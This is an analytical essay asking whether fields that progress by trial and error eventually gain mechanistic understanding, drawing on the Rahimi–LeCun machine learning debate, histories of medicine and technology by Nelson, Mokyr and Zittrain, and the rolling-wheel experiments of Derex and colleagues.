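# Whether fields that advance by trial and error come to understand how their methods work

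## The question and its terms

People often learn how to do something before they learn why it works. They try a remedy, a machine part or a line of code, keep whatever gives the better result, and start the next trial from there. A field can advance a long way like this while nobody in it can explain the results. Whether an explanation always follows is open to dispute. It may come eventually, as it did for many famous inventions. Or it may come only where somebody has good instruments and a reason to look, while people in some other fields go on indefinitely using methods they can't explain. The question is centuries old in medicine but recent in machine learning, where researchers have argued about it in public.

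Machine learning today relies mostly on neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which may number in the millions or even trillions. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on examples, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient descent. Engineers write the training program but not the weights it produces, so they can read every number in a network and still not know how it reaches a given answer. Interpretability is the study of how networks reach their answers.

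The argument broke out in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where Ali Rahimi of Google was accepting an award for an older paper written with Ben Recht. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy. The comparison was partly a compliment. Alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, much as machine learning researchers had built programs that beat people at Go and recognise speech. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and they could succeed at making glass without discovering that they were wrong. Rahimi did not want systems that govern healthcare and influence elections to rest on that kind of knowledge. In Hutson's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), François Chollet, another Google researcher, similarly describes a field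 that relies on "folklore and magic spells".

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the analogy insulting and wrong. He argued that in the history of technology, engineering artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", as the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He said this happens because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice. He worried most about what a demand for theory does to a field. By his account, researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that the networks worked. They did so because nothing guaranteed that training would settle on a good solution. He compared this to searching for lost car keys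 under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* was milder than the speech. He granted that alchemical approaches are important and speed everyone up, and denied that he was asking for more mathematics: "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems from which newcomers could learn what a few gifted builders of networks had picked up by running more experiments than anyone else. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigor they meant, above all, better experiments. They objected to empirical work that had narrowed to beating benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare methods). They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as a physicist would, to find out why a complicated system behaves as it does, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

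The addendum also makes the best technical point in the exchange, which is that trial and error makes it hard to tell what a network's design and its training procedure each contribute. Practitioners adjust the design until the usual training procedure can fit it, so the designs that survive are the ones that suit that procedure. A procedure that reduces training error faster can also leave the same network worse on new examples. The addendum openly acknowledges that one of the talk's examples was weak. The talk had presented a case of training that collapsed after a small change in how the computer rounded numbers, but a colleague traced the collapse to an ordinary software bug, in which a setting of 0.999 had become exactly 1 and the program then divided by zero. Other examples held up, including cases where changing only the order in which the computer added its numbers led training to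 a dramatically different solution.

Both men accepted that working methods tend to come before explanations, and LeCun told Rahimi to work on the theory. But LeCun feared that people would abandon good methods for lack of an explanation, while Rahimi feared that if researchers accepted "because it worked" as an explanation, most of them would be unable to build on the field's results. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, took a sensible middle position. It argued that LeCun is right if you want the keys, but that someone who wants to understand the terrain does well to start where the light is good and extend it outwards.

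LeCun also agreed, according to Synced, that simple theorems are good, but he suspected that there might be none specific to neural networks, for the same reason that the equations of fluid flow have no general formula for their solutions. The question is still unsettled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, while Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a field that still advances mainly by trial and error guided by performance and can still fairly be called "alchemical".

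### Mechanisms and their look-alikes

Judging such claims requires defining "advancing" and "understanding". Empirical progress is improvement in what a field can do or predict, achieved by trying variations and keeping those with better outcomes. It requires no theory, so a laboratory that tries ten network designs and keeps the most accurate has made empirical progress even if it chose the ten by guesswork.

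Mechanism is a more technical idea, and the account that most later philosophers start from comes out of biology. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. These must be organised, with the cells close together and the steps in the right order. If a mechanism is drawn as A→B→C, the explanation lies in the arrows, and there is a gap wherever nobody can say what activity an arrow stands for. Machamer and his co-authors call a description with such gaps a sketch. Later philosophers have loosened the definition to include mechanisms that run only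 once or irregularly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mechanisms in Science*, 2015), but have kept the core idea of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the effect to be explained.

A regularity in the data is different from a mechanism. In *Medical Progress*, Norton, Dellsén and colleagues give the example that people who do not floss are more likely to be obese, but a campaign for flossing would not make anyone thinner. Successful prediction is no better as a sign of mechanism. Barometer readings predict storms, but changing the reading would not stop a storm.

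General laws are the harder case, because they are so useful. When someone warms a balloon, it swells in accordance with the gas law, *PV = nRT*, where *P* is the pressure of the gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of it, *T* its absolute temperature and *R* a constant. For a fixed amount of gas at roughly constant pressure, volume must rise in step with temperature. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the law only shows that balloons always do this. The mechanism is that the gas molecules move faster when heated and strike the inside of the balloon with greater force. "Because someone heated it" is already an explanation in a sense, since it names the cause, but it lacks what a mechanism supplies, which is how the cause brings about the effect.

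Mechanistic understanding is knowing which parts produce an effect and how, well enough to predict what an untried intervention would do. The definition includes prediction because an account of parts can be intelligible and still be false. Machamer and colleagues describe James Watson's 1954 proposal for how cells put amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. He suggested that RNA has holes along it, each shaped by the surrounding chemical bases to fit a particular amino acid. The proposal involved real parts and a plausible activity, and it would have explained the ordering. Then biochemists found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA sits, is very similar from one species to another, although the DNA differs a great deal. Nearly identical holes could hardly produce such different proteins. The ordering actually depends on a separate messenger RNA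 and on weak chemical bonds between matching bases.

This definition is stricter than some. Norton and colleagues treat understanding as a matter of degree, and hold that anyone who can reliably manipulate a disease has at least a rudimentary understanding of it. That is reasonable for their purposes, but in this report it would settle the question by definition, because anyone with a treatment that works would count as having some understanding of it.

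Even the strict definition leaves open the level of explanation. One can explain a nerve cell's firing by its ion channels and then ask how an ion channel opens. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this point to neural networks. Some researchers hope to find the one true way to divide a network into parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that one exists, and would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. The date at which a field "came to understand" a technique therefore depends partly on how deep an explanation one asks for, and two historians can disagree about that date while agreeing on the facts.

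### Four questions to put to a case

Suppose the balloon is limp, and somebody hangs it over a radiator to tighten it. Four questions separate the things this person might know.

Trial and comparison are enough to establish whether a method works. For example, warming a limp balloon makes it taut, while a similar one left in a cold hallway stays limp. Whether a method works is worth asking even when the answer seems obvious, since physicians had explanations for why bloodletting cured certain diseases, and it did not cure them.

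*What does the method act on?* Warming a balloon makes it expand, and the warmth could act on the air inside or on the rubber. Someone who thinks the balloon expands because warmth loosens the rubber has a technique that works but is wrong about what it acts on.

*How do the parts produce the effect?* Faster molecules hit the rubber harder and push it outwards until the pull of the stretched rubber and the pressure of the outside air balance their push.

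*Does the account predict the result of an untried intervention?* If the trapped air is responsible, heating air in a sealed steel flask should raise the pressure on the walls, even though the flask hardly swells. The loose-rubber theory gives no reason to expect this.

The gas law would also have predicted what happens in the steel flask. A good law can be used to answer the last question for the quantities it mentions, without explaining how the parts produce the result. The molecular account also implies where the law will fail, because *PV = nRT* no longer holds once the gas is so compressed that the molecules themselves take up a good part of the space. Machine learning has similar formulas, called scaling laws, in which a network's final error falls as a power of the amount of computation, data or weights. Nguyen notes that these laws have held over many orders of magnitude. Engineers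 can use them to estimate the error of a network larger than any yet trained, but the laws do not explain what happens inside it.

Researchers can answer these questions years apart and in almost any order. Pharmacologists may know which protein a drug binds to without knowing why this relieves the symptom. An interpretability researcher may find that deleting one component of a network destroys some ability, which shows that the component matters but not what it computes. "We understand it" can mean having any of these answers, and much of the disagreement about whether understanding follows practice comes from people counting different answers as understanding.

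### Progress in science and progress in practice

Medicine needs one more distinction, which Norton and colleagues draw. Progress in medical science puts people in a position to understand a disease or a treatment, while progress in medical practice serves the aims of medicine, such as curing people. In one of their two invented cases, scientists discover a protein that gives people over a hundred another twenty years of life. The discovery would teach biologists a great deal about ageing but for now would help only the few centenarians alive. In the other, chemists replace a costly ingredient in a malaria drug with a cheap one. This would add little to medical science but would benefit a very large number of patients.

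Practice can improve without any new science. The paper's examples are doctors who involve patients in decisions and doctors who listen with more empathy, which leads patients to disclose more and improves diagnoses. Knowledge can also grow without helping patients. William Harvey showed that the heart works as a pump, but this arguably did nothing for medical practice. If so, Norton and his co-authors would call it scientific progress but not *medical* scientific progress.

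That last verdict shows the limits of their scheme as evidence. On their account, progress in medical science always brings progress in practice, but only because they define it that way. They do not claim to have found that understanding improves treatment. The scheme also doesn't cover how a treatment that works might lead to an explanation of it. It does show that progress in science and progress in practice need separate records. A list of effective drugs is evidence about practice, and it can grow while the explanations fall further behind, which Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt.

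Norton and his co-authors also hold that medical science progresses only when knowledge reaches the people who could use it, a condition that applies well outside medicine. In their example, researchers find a cure for Alzheimer's disease and understand exactly how it works, but keep it secret until they die to protect their jobs, so medical science has not progressed. By the same standard, a skilled builder of networks whose intuitions nobody else can learn has not advanced the field's understanding much, which is close to Rahimi's complaint.

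### Three claims of different strength

The strongest claim about trial and error, the inevitability claim, is that every field that keeps progressing empirically will eventually gain mechanistic understanding. A weaker claim is that empirical progress makes understanding more likely and that most progressing fields reach it. The conditional claim is that practice leads to understanding under certain conditions, such as when experiments can isolate one factor at a time, instruments can show the relevant parts, and somebody has a reason to look.

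LeCun argues from history that artifacts come before theories. This would be true whether every artifact eventually got a theory or most never did, so his argument doesn't establish how often theories follow.

A deeper problem with the inevitability claim is that "in the end" sets no deadline. If a critic points to a treatment that has worked for two hundred years without an explanation, a defender can answer that the explanation is still to come, and can say so again after another two hundred. Every success counts as support for the claim, but refuting it by observation would require watching a field forever. A field that stops advancing doesn't count against it either, because the claim covers only fields that keep progressing. Adding a deadline makes the claim testable. A single case could refute "within fifty years of the first reliable success", while testing "in most cases, within fifty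 years" would require counting cases.

Instead of waiting forever for an explanation, one could try to show that none exists. Nguyen raises the possibility that some networks carry out computations that have no short or humanly comprehensible description. Nobody has proved this of the networks people use. LeCun's comparison with fluid flow supports the idea less than it seems to, because a field can understand a mechanism without having a simple theorem that describes it. Physicists know what forces act on each small portion of a fluid and lack only a general formula for the result.

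To test the tendency claim, one has to collect techniques by some rule that ignores whether anyone has explained them, and then look up how many have an explanation and how long it took. One can learn almost nothing about the rate from a list of famous inventions whose theory came later, because such a list leaves out every technique that is still unexplained. If scientists had explained thirty of a hundred techniques found by trial, a historian looking for cases in which theory followed practice would have to choose from those thirty. If they had explained ninety-five, the historian's five or six best examples might be exactly the same.

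The conditional claim needs the same care. If one decides that a field had good enough instruments only after seeing that it succeeded, the conditions will fit every case and cannot predict which fields will succeed. They have to be specified beforehand. The cases that matter most are fields that have every advantage but still cannot explain their methods, and fields that found the mechanism with poor instruments and no obvious reason to look.

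## Theories of how practice and understanding develop together

Computing and medicine improved enormously during the twentieth century, but it is hard to show that schools became much better at teaching children. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, the economist Richard Nelson (2002) asked what explains the difference. His answer is also a theory of when trial and error leads to understanding, and one could check its conditions before knowing how a field turned out.

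### Experiments first, science second

Nelson observes that any complicated skill combines practice with understanding. A heart surgeon, for example, mostly follows routine but draws on knowledge of the body when something looks wrong. Across a field, practice and understanding develop together. Engineers who develop a new product usually learn something that applies beyond it, and what they learn suggests the next product. Some trial and error remains, because inventors nearly always try things whose results they can't fully predict or test without using them.

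A strong science lets inventors rule out many dead ends in advance and test ideas in a wind tunnel or a small pilot plant before building the real thing. Nelson and Edward Wolff had earlier found that technology advances faster in industries that draw on strong sciences, but this doesn't explain why some industries have strong sciences to draw on.

Nelson's "tentative explanation" is that people can build a good applied science where the practice lends itself to experiment. This reverses the usual view that good science makes experiments productive. Researchers must be able to specify exactly what they changed, find out reliably whether the change helped, and get the same result when they repeat it elsewhere. Otherwise they can't build on each other's work. It also helps greatly if they can study the technology in a laboratory, provided that what works there still works in everyday use.

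Education fails on nearly all these counts. Phonics, for example, teaches reading through the sounds that letters stand for. Nelson points out in *Bounded Rationality, Cognitive Maps, and Trial and Error Learning* that few schools use it in a pure form, and that the details vary by teacher and even by pupil. A trial of phonics therefore compares two loosely defined sets of teaching practices. The lasting effects of a teaching method may take years to appear, and they also depend on a child's classmates and home life. For decades, methods that did well in experimental schools have done poorly when other schools copied them.

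As a result, education findings that bear on the classroom tend to be vague, such as the US National Research Council's 1999 advice that teachers should engage pupils' preconceptions. The precise findings come from brain science, where researchers get their precision by working far from any classroom. Nelson contrasts this with the discovery that citrus fruit prevents scurvy, which ships' captains could act on without any theory. He doesn't blame the researchers. The obstacle is partly a matter of choice, because a society could standardise its schools much further and learn more from each trial, but few people would drug disruptive children or jail the parents of truants to get cleaner experiments.

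By Nelson's own account, schools have hardly improved, so education is not an example of a field that kept advancing without understanding how its methods work. It therefore doesn't count against the inevitability claim.

Nelson argues that the ability to experiment is necessary for a strong applied science but not sufficient. A strong science of something nobody can experiment on would therefore refute his theory, but a field with ideal experiments and no science would not. Astronomy is the obvious candidate for a counterexample. Nelson replies that astronomers draw on experimental physics, and that their observations are precise enough to serve almost as well as experiments. That is reasonable, but it loosens the condition from experiment to good data of any kind. He also grants that some technologies, such as radio, grew out of science that nobody had pursued for practical ends.

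Breast cancer shows another danger. Its treatments are physical and fairly easy to specify, yet in 2002 doctors still disagreed about which of them worked. Nelson blames poor feedback, since it can take many years to learn whether treated patients live longer, and he counts the case as strong support for his view. But he did not rate fields for ease of experiment before looking at the state of their science, although one could have predicted the slow feedback in breast cancer beforehand. He relies on a handful of contrasts that he chose himself, and he calls his explanations speculations. Machine learning would rate highly for ease of experiment, since neural networks are easy to experiment on and measure.

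Nelson (2007) later described an even looser link between treatment and understanding in *How Medical Know-how Progresses*. In the preceding decades, surgeons had transformed the treatment of cataracts by replacing the clouded lens of the eye with a plastic one, and hardly any of the inventions involved depended on knowing more about the eye. Stents, the small tubes that hold clogged arteries open, similarly owed little to new knowledge of why arteries clog. By contrast, scientists had traced cystic fibrosis to a genetic defect that upsets the balance of sodium and chloride in cells, but in 2007 they had no cure, and doctors had found most of the effective treatments pragmatically. (Drugs that act on the faulty protein reached patients from 2012.) A field can evidently progress by using advances in plastics or electronics without explaining its own subject.

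### A search among 36 paths

Even a field with good experiments may lack the instruments to see what matters. Nelson shows this with a model small enough to check by hand. A walker repeatedly chooses among 36 paths, each with a fixed merit that she learns only at the end. She can identify a path only by certain marks at its start, and if several paths carry the same visible mark, chance decides which one she gets. In this model, a theory is a belief that a particular mark leads to good paths, and its practical value is the average merit of the paths that carry that mark.

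Six of the 36 paths have asterisks. One has a single asterisk, another has two, and so on up to six, and the merit of each of these six paths equals its number of asterisks. Of the other thirty, half have a merit of 0 and half have a merit of 1. The merits add up to 21 + 15 = 36, so choosing at random yields an average of 1. Only the asterisks affect merit systematically, and Nelson scattered the other features more or less at random.

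At first the walker's eyesight is poor. She notices that some paths have an X and others have something like a rail line. The six paths with an X average 2.5 (15/6) and the eight with a rail line average about 2.6 (21/8), so she would have trouble telling which mark is the better guide. The X is unrelated to a path's merit, but the rail line is partly informative because the paths that look that way to her include all six asterisk paths, along with two worthless ones.

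Then she gets glasses. She can now see that some of the Xs have a small x beside them, and the three paths with a lone X average 11/3, or about 3.7. She can also see that the rail lines are rows of crosses, which she can count. Four paths have seven crosses and average 13/4, but they are worth 0, 2, 5 and 6, so choosing a path with seven crosses can get her 6 one day and nothing the next. Choosing a path with more or fewer crosses doesn't reliably help either, since the path with three crosses is worth 3, the one with five is worth nothing and the one with eight is worth 1.

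She needs a stronger pair of glasses to see that some of the crosses are asterisks. Paths with any asterisks have an average merit of 21/6, or 3.5, which is less than she gets from the lone X. If she went by these averages, she would keep the X, which is a coincidence, and discard the asterisks, which are the real cause. She does better only when she counts the asterisks, because each additional one adds exactly one to the merit, and six always lead to a merit of 6.

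| Rule for choosing | Eyesight needed | Paths that fit | Average merit | Useful in a new layout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any path | none | 36 | 1 | same as before |
| An X | poor | 6 | 15/6 = 2.5 | no |
| A rail line | poor | 8 | 21/8 ≈ 2.6 | partly |
| An X without an x | first glasses | 3 | 11/3 ≈ 3.7 | no |
| Seven crosses | first glasses | 4 | 13/4 ≈ 3.3 | perhaps a little |
| Any asterisk | stronger glasses | 6 | 21/6 = 3.5 | yes |
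| Six asterisks | stronger glasses | 1 | 6 | yes |

If the layout changes and the irrelevant marks fall on different paths, the lone X can be expected to average about 1, no better than choosing blindly, while six asterisks still lead to the path worth 6. A coincidence as good as the lone X is rare, since only 55 of the 7,140 ways to pick three paths out of 36 give a total of 11 or more. But someone who tried a hundred irrelevant marks, each on three random paths, would have a slightly better than even chance of finding one that good. Fields that try many things are therefore likely to collect rules that worked only by coincidence.

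The walker could not have found the true rule without the glasses, however many trials she made. A row of plain crosses and a row with asterisks looked identical to her, so more walking would only have given her a more accurate average across the two kinds of row. This is a good argument against the idea that persistent trial and error is enough.

The model is also limited. The walker can tell how good each path is immediately and without error, but doctors treating early cancers can't judge their treatments that way. Her glasses come from outside the model, and nothing she does on the paths helps to make them. Nelson also built in a simple rule for her to find. If she finds it, she has only a law, like the gas law for balloons, and still doesn't know how asterisks make a path good. The model shows how people come to replace a coincidence with a dependable regularity, but it doesn't show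 how they find a mechanism.

### Bad air and germs

In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, many physicians believed that foul-smelling air, or miasma, caused epidemics. They were wrong, but the clean-up campaigns this belief inspired generally did more good than harm, because smelly filth often carries disease. In the model's terms, miasma was like the rail line, a blurred view of something that mattered. By contrast, bloodletting, which was based on the false theory that illness came from an imbalance of bodily fluids, usually left patients worse off.

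A blurred theory fails when the sign and the cause don't occur together. For example, water can carry cholera without smelling of anything. Once doctors accepted that microbes cause infectious diseases and learned to tell the microbes apart, they could target the water supply for cholera and typhoid, and mosquitoes for malaria.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1998) recounts in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* that Girolamo Fracastoro proposed a germ theory in the sixteenth century and others proposed it again, but it didn't influence medical practice until late in the nineteenth. Physicians first needed microscopes and controlled experiments that would let them see microbes and show what they did.

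Some evidence seemed to count against the germ theory. The sanitary scientist Max von Pettenkofer tried to refute it by publicly drinking a glass of water full of cholera germs, and came to no great harm. He and the pathologist Rudolf Virchow both rejected bacteriology, yet between them they made Munich and Berlin healthy cities. Mokyr thinks the germ theory prevailed because its recommendations worked, and mentions Emil von Behring's success against diphtheria in 1890. He adds that inferring a theory's truth from the success of its recommendations is not strictly valid, since false theories such as miasma have also yielded good advice. A success supports one theory over another only if the two would have recommended different things.

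A correct general theory may be of little use by itself. In Nelson's example, good paths are those that pass by water. A walker still has to recognise the local signs of water, whether of a lake or a river, and if she already knows them, the theory adds nothing to her choices. Similarly, doctors who knew that germs cause infections still had to find out which germ was responsible for a disease and how to stop it. New instruments don't always lead to new theory, either. The chronometer saved ships by letting navigators find their longitude at sea, but navigators had long known why longitude mattered.

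### Techniques that stop improving

Nelson asks what makes understanding possible. Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, argues that a technique nobody understands soon stops improving.

Mokyr defines a technique as a set of instructions for making use of nature, like a recipe. Its epistemic base is the knowledge of nature on which it rests. The base may be wide, as it is for a laptop computer, or so narrow that it consists only of knowing that the technique works. Mokyr calls a technique with the narrowest base a singleton. Farmers used to sow clover because they had seen that it made fields more fertile. They did not know that clover adds nitrogen to the soil, or that bacteria living with the plant supply the nitrogen.

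Mokyr (1999) argues in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that improvements to a technique quickly run into diminishing returns when people understand little about why it works. People who know why a technique works can choose which adjustments to try and adapt it when circumstances change, while those who know only that it works have to vary it more or less at random. His best example is Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine, discovered in 1796 without an understanding of why it worked. It was one of the most successful discoveries of this kind in history, but it led to no other vaccine until germ theory was accepted decades later, and improper use helped cause flare-ups of smallpox until the end of the nineteenth century. The use of fertiliser also improved only slowly from ancient times until organic chemistry and systematic field experiments arrived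 around 1840.

Mokyr, in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, compares the epistemic base to a fixed factor of production. If a farmer puts more and more labour into the same field, each extra hour adds less to the harvest, and there may be a ceiling. Tinkering on a fixed base of knowledge has diminishing returns in the same way. Widening the base makes further tinkering more productive, although past some point widening it also brings diminishing returns. Mokyr uses this to explain why the Industrial Revolution continued, whereas a burst of inventions in the fifteenth century had died out. By the late eighteenth century, new techniques were giving people questions and instruments for studying nature, and people were using the answers to improve the techniques.

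If Mokyr is right, the inevitability claim looks much stronger. A field that learned nothing about why its methods work would stop progressing, so only fields that learn would keep progressing. But this argument has two gaps.

Mokyr's epistemic base includes any regularity that people have noticed in nature, and it need not contain a mechanism or even be true. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari, 2026), a critical review of Mokyr's work, describes the engineer John Smeaton, whom Mokyr treats as a model of the period's approach. Smeaton built scale models of waterwheels and measured which designs performed best under which conditions, without necessarily caring why. Orderly measurement, which falls well short of mechanistic understanding, sustained this kind of progress.

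The other gap is that even if each singleton levels off, a field can keep improving as long as researchers find new ones to replace the old. Mokyr concedes that drug research still has an element of "try every bottle on the shelf". He expects this luck to run out, because the chance of stumbling on an invention falls as problems become more complex and as more lucky finds have already been made. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how fast it happens.

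Nelson disagrees with Mokyr more than their shared vocabulary suggests. He holds that a technology can keep advancing even if the science behind it is weak, as long as people can generate variations, judge them and repeat the good ones. So in a field that measures its results very well but can explain little about them, Nelson would allow for steady progress, while Mokyr would expect a plateau. Engineers have kept improving neural networks for well over a decade, which seems to support Nelson. Mokyr could reply that scaling laws and similar findings have widened the field's epistemic base. But if any useful regularity counts, it is hard to imagine lasting progress that would refute him.

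The statistical evidence doesn't settle the matter. Nuvolari reports a study by James Dowey, which found more inventive activity in British counties with more learned societies, public libraries and similar institutions. Squicciarini and Voigtländer's study, which uses subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* to measure how many highly knowledgeable people each region of eighteenth-century France had, also supports Mokyr. These results suggest that access to knowledge helps invention in general. Testing the claim about narrow bases would require following individual techniques to see whether the unexplained ones stopped improving sooner. It would also require accounting for economic incentives. Robert Allen attributes Britain's early lead to high wages and cheap energy, which made labour-saving machines profitable there before they were profitable elsewhere. A technique might also stop improving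 because further improvement isn't profitable.

### Intellectual debt

Mokyr argues that techniques stall when nobody can explain them, but Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar, worries about unexplained techniques that keep working. According to its package insert, nobody knows how modafinil keeps people awake. Zittrain compares using such a drug to taking out a loan, because patients get the benefit now and leave the explanation for later. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. Scientists explain some drugs within a few years, take about a century to explain others, such as aspirin, and never explain some at all.

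Unlike a borrower, who must eventually repay the bank, a field can keep using a method without explaining it, because nobody demands an explanation. A company that sells a working method may be content without a theory of it, and the academics who would like to explain it may have no access to the method or the data behind it. If public funders also start to reward answers over explanations, academics will put answers first too. Some relationships in nature, like the network computations that Nguyen has in mind, may have no explanation a person could grasp. In those cases the comparison with debt fails, because nobody could supply the missing explanation.

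Unexplained methods also cause trouble in combination. Pharmacologists can predict a clash between two drugs if they know that both act on the same enzyme, but if they don't know how the drugs work, they have to test them together. The number of tests soon becomes too large to run. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. In practice, many interactions are discovered only after they have harmed patients. Zittrain expects something similar as machine-learning systems begin to take in one another's output.

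He illustrates this with two booksellers on Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the cheapest copy of an ordinary used book about flies cost over 1.7 million dollars. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, presumably to be the cheapest. The rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's, perhaps because it had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. The product of the two percentages is about 127%, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, a 50-dollar book passes 1.7 million dollars in about six weeks.

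The example does not fully support Zittrain's argument. Both pricing rules were simple, and understanding them did not prevent the absurd result. It did allow a quick diagnosis, because Eisen could work out the cause from a few days' prices. Nobody can do the same for two large trained networks. Zittrain also gives no figures showing that unexplained systems clash more often than explained ones.

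His account predicts that the stock of unexplained methods will grow fastest where people can make money from answers without explaining them, and that surprises from combining methods will grow faster than the number of methods. Evidence that scientists were steadily explaining the methods already in use would count against it. So would a finding that well-understood drugs interact unexpectedly as often as poorly understood ones.

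### Whether success removes the reason to look

When a method works, people may stop asking why. Nelson argues that people have no reason to experiment if searching for a better theory takes any resources and they are confident that their present theory is about as good as they can get. On this argument, success is most dangerous when a false theory performs well, because the results give no one a reason to doubt it.

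Mokyr argues, on the contrary, that techniques that work for no known reason naturally attract researchers. They want to know, for example, why aspirin relieves pain, or why a waterwheel is more efficient when the water reaches it from above than from below. Nelson himself later wrote that unexplained treatments often make attractive targets for research.

These views are compatible if they describe different people. A doctor whose prescriptions work has little need to know how they work. For a biochemist, the same drug has an effect that certainly exists but is unexplained, which makes it a safer subject to study than a speculative one. Success therefore removes the motive to understand a method only where its users are the only people able to study it. According to Nelson, firms develop the products in most modern technologies, while universities and public laboratories do much of the explaining.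 That arrangement depends on outsiders being able to study the firms' products, and Zittrain fears that they increasingly cannot.

Resistance to a method can also give its inventor a strong reason to find out how it works. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the official summary of the award, gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who found that far fewer mothers died if hospital staff washed their hands. It suggests that his colleagues might have listened sooner if he had been able to show why. Jenner had much less reason to look for a mechanism, because his vaccine so plainly worked that people adopted it without an explanation.

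So explanations should come sooner for methods that outsiders can study and that sometimes fail or meet with disbelief than for methods that work smoothly and that outsiders can't study. Neither economist has tested this. Mokyr reports that over the last two centuries people have "often" widened the epistemic base of a technique after its invention, sometimes because of the invention itself. He gives examples, but no figure for how often this didn't happen.

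## Laboratory experiments on improving a device without understanding it

Nobody can rerun the history of a technology such as the waterwheel, so psychologists use very small laboratory experiments to study whether people can keep improving a device without learning why it works. They give someone an unfamiliar device to improve, pass the results to the next person, and test what each person understands. Much of the evidence comes from a single device, a wheel that rolls down a short track.

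### The wheel in Lille

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the original wheel experiment in 2019. They recruited 140 students in Lille, France, and arranged them in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll as fast as possible down about a metre of sloping track, and earned more for faster wheels. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the student could set at any of 12 positions, so 12⁴ = 20,736 different wheels were possible. Each student after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds.

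The wheel's speed depends on two properties. The first is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. Each weight adds to it in proportion to the square of its distance from the axle. The innermost position was 6.5 centimetres from the axle and the outermost about 37, so moving a weight from the innermost to the outermost multiplies its contribution by about 33. Wheels with their weights close to the axle therefore pick up speed more easily.

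The other property is the position of the centre of mass, the point at which the wheel would balance. If the top weight and the downhill weight sit further out than the other two, the centre of mass lies above the axle and towards the downhill side, and gravity gives the wheel a better start. But moving weights outwards also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise between the two effects. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex later simulated the wheel on a computer. Their fastest setting had the top weight at position 5, the downhill weight at 3 and the other two at 1, the closest position to the axle.

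In 14 of the Lille chains, students passed on only their wheels and speeds. The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154.

After their five attempts, the students predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five. The average score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth. Random guessing among the three permitted answers ("wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference") would earn 3.3, so the students had some understanding of the wheels, but the later students understood no more than the earlier ones.

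The experiment does not rule out some improvement in understanding. The 95% interval for the change from one student to the next ran from a loss of 0.34 of a correct answer to a gain of 0.25, so a gain of one whole answer over four handovers would still fit the data. But the results rule out a rise in understanding anywhere near as large as the rise in speed, which closed about 70% of the gap between the first students' wheels and the best possible one.

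### What happens when people pass on theories

Students in the other 14 chains could also leave their successor a written theory of up to 340 characters, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The theories did not make the wheels improve faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, and only six one that covered both. The other 18 received an irrelevant theory.

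A correct theory about one variable improved a student's understanding of that variable but reduced their understanding of the other. Students who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an off-centre wheel would do. Students who had inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in understanding. The gap therefore probably came from which wheels the theory led students to try. Still, the fifth students in chains with theories did slightly better on the test than the fifth students in chains without them.

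Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, tested the effect of theories directly by choosing which one, if any, each of 200 people received. There were five groups of 40. One group received no theory, one a correct theory, one a half-correct theory about inertia, one a half-correct theory about the centre of mass, and one a misleading theory that the vertical weights should be further out than the horizontal ones. Everyone then had five attempts with accurate feedback, followed by a final wheel that paid triple.

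| Theory received | Wrote that theory at the end | Wrote it at the end without having received any | Final wheel, compared with the group that had no theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both variables | 45% | 0% | faster |
| Inertia only | 63% | 43% | faster |
| Centre of mass only | 45% | 18% | about the same |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% | about the same |

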